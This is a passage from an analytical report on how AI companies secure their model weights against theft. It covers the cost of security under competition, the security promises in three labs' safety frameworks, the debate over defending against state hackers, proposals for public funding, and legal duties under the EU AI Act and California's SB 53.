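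Competition also raises the price of security. Suppose each $100 million a lab spends on security delays its models enough that the lab loses $300 million of business to rivals. Each dollar of security then costs the lab four dollars. In the original example, the best spend falls from $347 million to about $124 million, and the remaining risk doubles to 8.9%. If rivals had to adopt the same measures, they would face the same delays, and the lab would lose much less business to them. It could then afford to spend closer to $347 million.

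Several writers doubt that one company will adopt the strictest measures alone. Brundage argued in early 2025 that, with rivals only a few months behind, no company could accept a measure that slowed research by 50% or drove researchers to a nearby rival. Most measures are much less disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually and do as much as they think competition allows. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, which shows that a leading lab will accept some delay, but that delay was far smaller than a 50% slowdown.

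Competitors also find it hard to trust one another's security efforts. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models companies whose security spending is hidden from their clients and finds that they spend too little. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, argues that a developer can't simply demonstrate its security level. Each company may therefore suspect that the others are spending too little on security.

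Companies still have reasons to protect themselves. Their models are valuable property, a serious breach could slow them down later, and good security may help them win government work. In his February talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) judged these incentives strong enough to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team, but he said the estimate was not well calibrated, and company budgets and the threat have both grown since.

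### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and which protections it will apply if it finds them. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These documents are the closest the companies have come to saying publicly how much security each intends to buy.

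AI Lab Watch compared the security sections of three of them, in the versions that applied in 2025.

| Company | What it promised | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 should protect the weights against most attackers; a later standard, ASL-4, should protect against states | ASL-3 excludes states that target the company specifically, about ten very well-resourced other groups, and many insiders; ASL-4 had no detailed requirements |
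| Google DeepMind | Security "generally aligned with" levels from RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | The levels are recommendations, and DeepMind may not adopt them if other developers don't |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard covering general security themes, with a stricter "Critical" standard to follow | The High standard does not name the attackers it should stop |

DeepMind's text is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. It recommended about SL4 once AI does nearly all of the company's AI research, and about SL3 for models slightly below that. Nevo criticised its choice of SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, because SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's text was vaguer. AI Lab Watch thought its High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but based this on the text's general language rather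 than a test of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since described more specific controls, including the network restrictions it announced in August 2026.

#### Anthropic's change on insiders

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it in 2025. The revised standard doesn't cover threats from insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objects that this exclusion probably applies to many employees. It adds that the exclusion also leaves the company vulnerable to many outside hackers, who may take over one of those employees' accounts.

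AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard in time, but offers no direct evidence of this motive. Anthropic later admitted that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it had made, which is consistent with that explanation. A company may still do better to publish a narrower promise it can keep than to break a broader one, provided it says clearly what has changed.

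Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 recommends SL4 to the whole industry. This partly meets an earlier request from AI Lab Watch that companies say what level of security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors. But the recommendation doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 by any date if its rivals don't.

#### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, all three companies allowed themselves to lower their protections in response to another developer's actions. Anthropic could do so if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI first had to confirm that a rival had released a model with such a capability and without equivalent safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the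 overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

There is a sensible argument for these clauses, since one careful company may bear a heavy cost without making the world much safer if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But each company can point to another to justify its own choices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry over time.

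Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could evidently have made better promises. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification, and that many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions.

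The scores cover all of risk management, not just security, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company with excellent security but a vague document would score badly. Vagueness is still a problem, though, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't tell what would break it.

### Whether security against states is worth attempting

Brundage half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees but considers the view reasonable.

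Attackers have succeeded against targets that had strong reasons to protect themselves. According to Ladish, Chinese attackers stole many of the plans for the US F-35 fighter after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property. They first breached less secure companies on the project, then used that access to reach others. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including details from security clearance forms that a spy could use for blackmail. Brundage also cites the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had taken very serious steps to secure. The operation reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he expected that training a single leading model would soon cost more than that.

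These cases show that determined states can defeat serious defences. Ladish thinks that the best state hackers can get into almost any target, but that the expense forces them to choose which ones to attack. Each previously unknown software flaw they use may be discovered and fixed, and replacing it can cost millions of dollars. Better security is therefore still useful, even if it can't make theft impossible.

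#### The case for defending the weights

Brundage responds to the pessimists by proposing that companies protect fewer things, but protect them better. He suspects guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, but thinks the weights are practical to defend because they are large and few people need direct access to them. He imagines data centres where weights can't leave without several people's approval, cables carry only expected kinds of data, and well-funded teams regularly try to break in to test the defences. A company could apply the strictest settings to only a few models.

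Gordon and Loeb's second formula supports giving up on some secrets. In that formula, spending raises the original chance of a breach to a higher power:

*S*(*z*) = *v*^(*az* + 1)

Spending 1/*a* squares the chance of a breach, which cuts a 50% risk to 25% but a 95% risk only to about 90%. In one numerical example, protection was worth buying only when the initial risk was between about 10% and 70%. The risk for an idea that hundreds of people know and discuss may be above that range. This is only one possible formula, though, and Brundage himself thinks some algorithmic secrets deserve protection for a time.

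The weights may matter less if a rival can build a similar model cheaply, as many people thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had done in early 2025, or train an imitation on the original model's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage argues that DeepSeek's full costs were much higher than the widely quoted few million dollars, and that its model still scored below OpenAI's best on various tests. He expects that some weights will always be worth stealing because they cost billions to make or are used for especially sensitive work.

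Brundage also points to things that people have managed to protect, such as nuclear weapons and the secret cryptographic keys that secure websites depend on. Both comparisons are encouraging but imperfect. A key is short and can stay inside one guarded device, whereas a frontier model's weights have to run on many chips at once and move to new data centres. Keeping nuclear weapons both secure and usable has taken billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years, by Brundage's count.

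#### What the disagreement turns on

The critics who say companies are not on track mostly agree with Brundage that the problem can be solved. Ladish called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science. AI Lab Watch considers plans for SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for powerful future models, but did not think in 2025 that labs needed SL5 yet. It wanted labs to prepare to switch to SL5 quickly, starting with work that AI tools won't soon be able to speed up. It fears that once a model can greatly accelerate AI research, a developer whose model can immediately be stolen won't be able to put safety first without being overtaken.

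The sceptics can use this argument against security, because security that slows the developer also reduces its lead. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Security that slows its research by 10% for two years sets it back 2.4 months. Judged only by its effect on the lead, that security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a theft by more than 40 percentage points. A 50% slowdown would set the lab back 12 months, twice its lead, and no reduction in risk could justify that delay on the same measure.

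Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much security slows research, and no lab has published a measurement of this. The calculation also leaves out harm that doesn't depend on who is ahead. If terrorists could use the stolen weights, or if the thief were less careful than the developer with a model that the developer could barely control, society might reasonably accept a longer delay.

### Public money

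Some of the disagreement would disappear if security became cheaper. Brundage proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for tools that many companies could share. His priorities are confidential computing that works for full-sized models, and well-documented software that lets staff use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. A company that developed such tools itself would gain only part of their benefit, which is a standard argument for public funding of research.

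Nevo goes further and proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, led by the White House. It would give the United States the option of SL5 without requiring any company to use it at once. Among other things, government agencies would:

- audit the software that AI companies rely on, and develop ways to rewrite insecure parts;
- fund tamper-resistant hardware and help companies use technology the government already has;
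- map the supply chain from factory to data centre;
- help companies screen staff and warn them of foreign threats; and
- test important AI systems every quarter with the methods that real intelligence services use.

The most expensive part is a new kind of data centre. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. The government would then own full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. He estimates that the full-scale sites would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, but gives no total for the programme. For comparison, $30 billion would be about 4% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spending on computing.

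Public funding would address both incentive problems Nevo describes, since taxpayers share the benefits of security and no single lab would fall behind by paying for it. But preparing SL5 wouldn't settle when a lab must switch it on, and a lab that did so alone would still slow down. Ladish also favours a partnership with government, although the summary of his talk notes that government involvement carries its own risks. For example, a state that owns the most secure data centres would gain considerable influence over who can use the most capable models.

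The clearest government help for AI companies so far has come after a suspected crime, as in the Ding and Alfozan cases. Prosecution may deter some insiders who live in the United States, but it does little to deter an intelligence officer working from abroad.

### Legal duties

Two sets of rules now refer to safety frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts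 as a violation.

A fine of that size would barely affect the calculation in the Gordon-Loeb model. The company in the first example stood to lose $10 billion from a theft, so another $1 million would raise the loss by 0.01%. The legal duty may matter more through publicity and the risk of lawsuits, or because staff can point to it when they ask for a larger budget.

The Bank of Canada paper examines two stronger approaches. A regulator can set a minimum level of security spending, or the law can make companies bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. In the paper's model, either rule brings spending up to the most efficient level achievable. AI developers are a harder case because many possible victims of a theft are not their clients, and a company may not have the money to pay for a $100 billion disaster. A lab could also meet a minimum set in dollars by spending wastefully,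 so a regulator would probably need to specify which attackers a lab must be able to stop and send testers to check.

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own published framework, so what counts as a violation depends on what the developer chose to write. This gives the developer a reason to keep its promises, but also to make them modest or to narrow them before they become difficult to meet.
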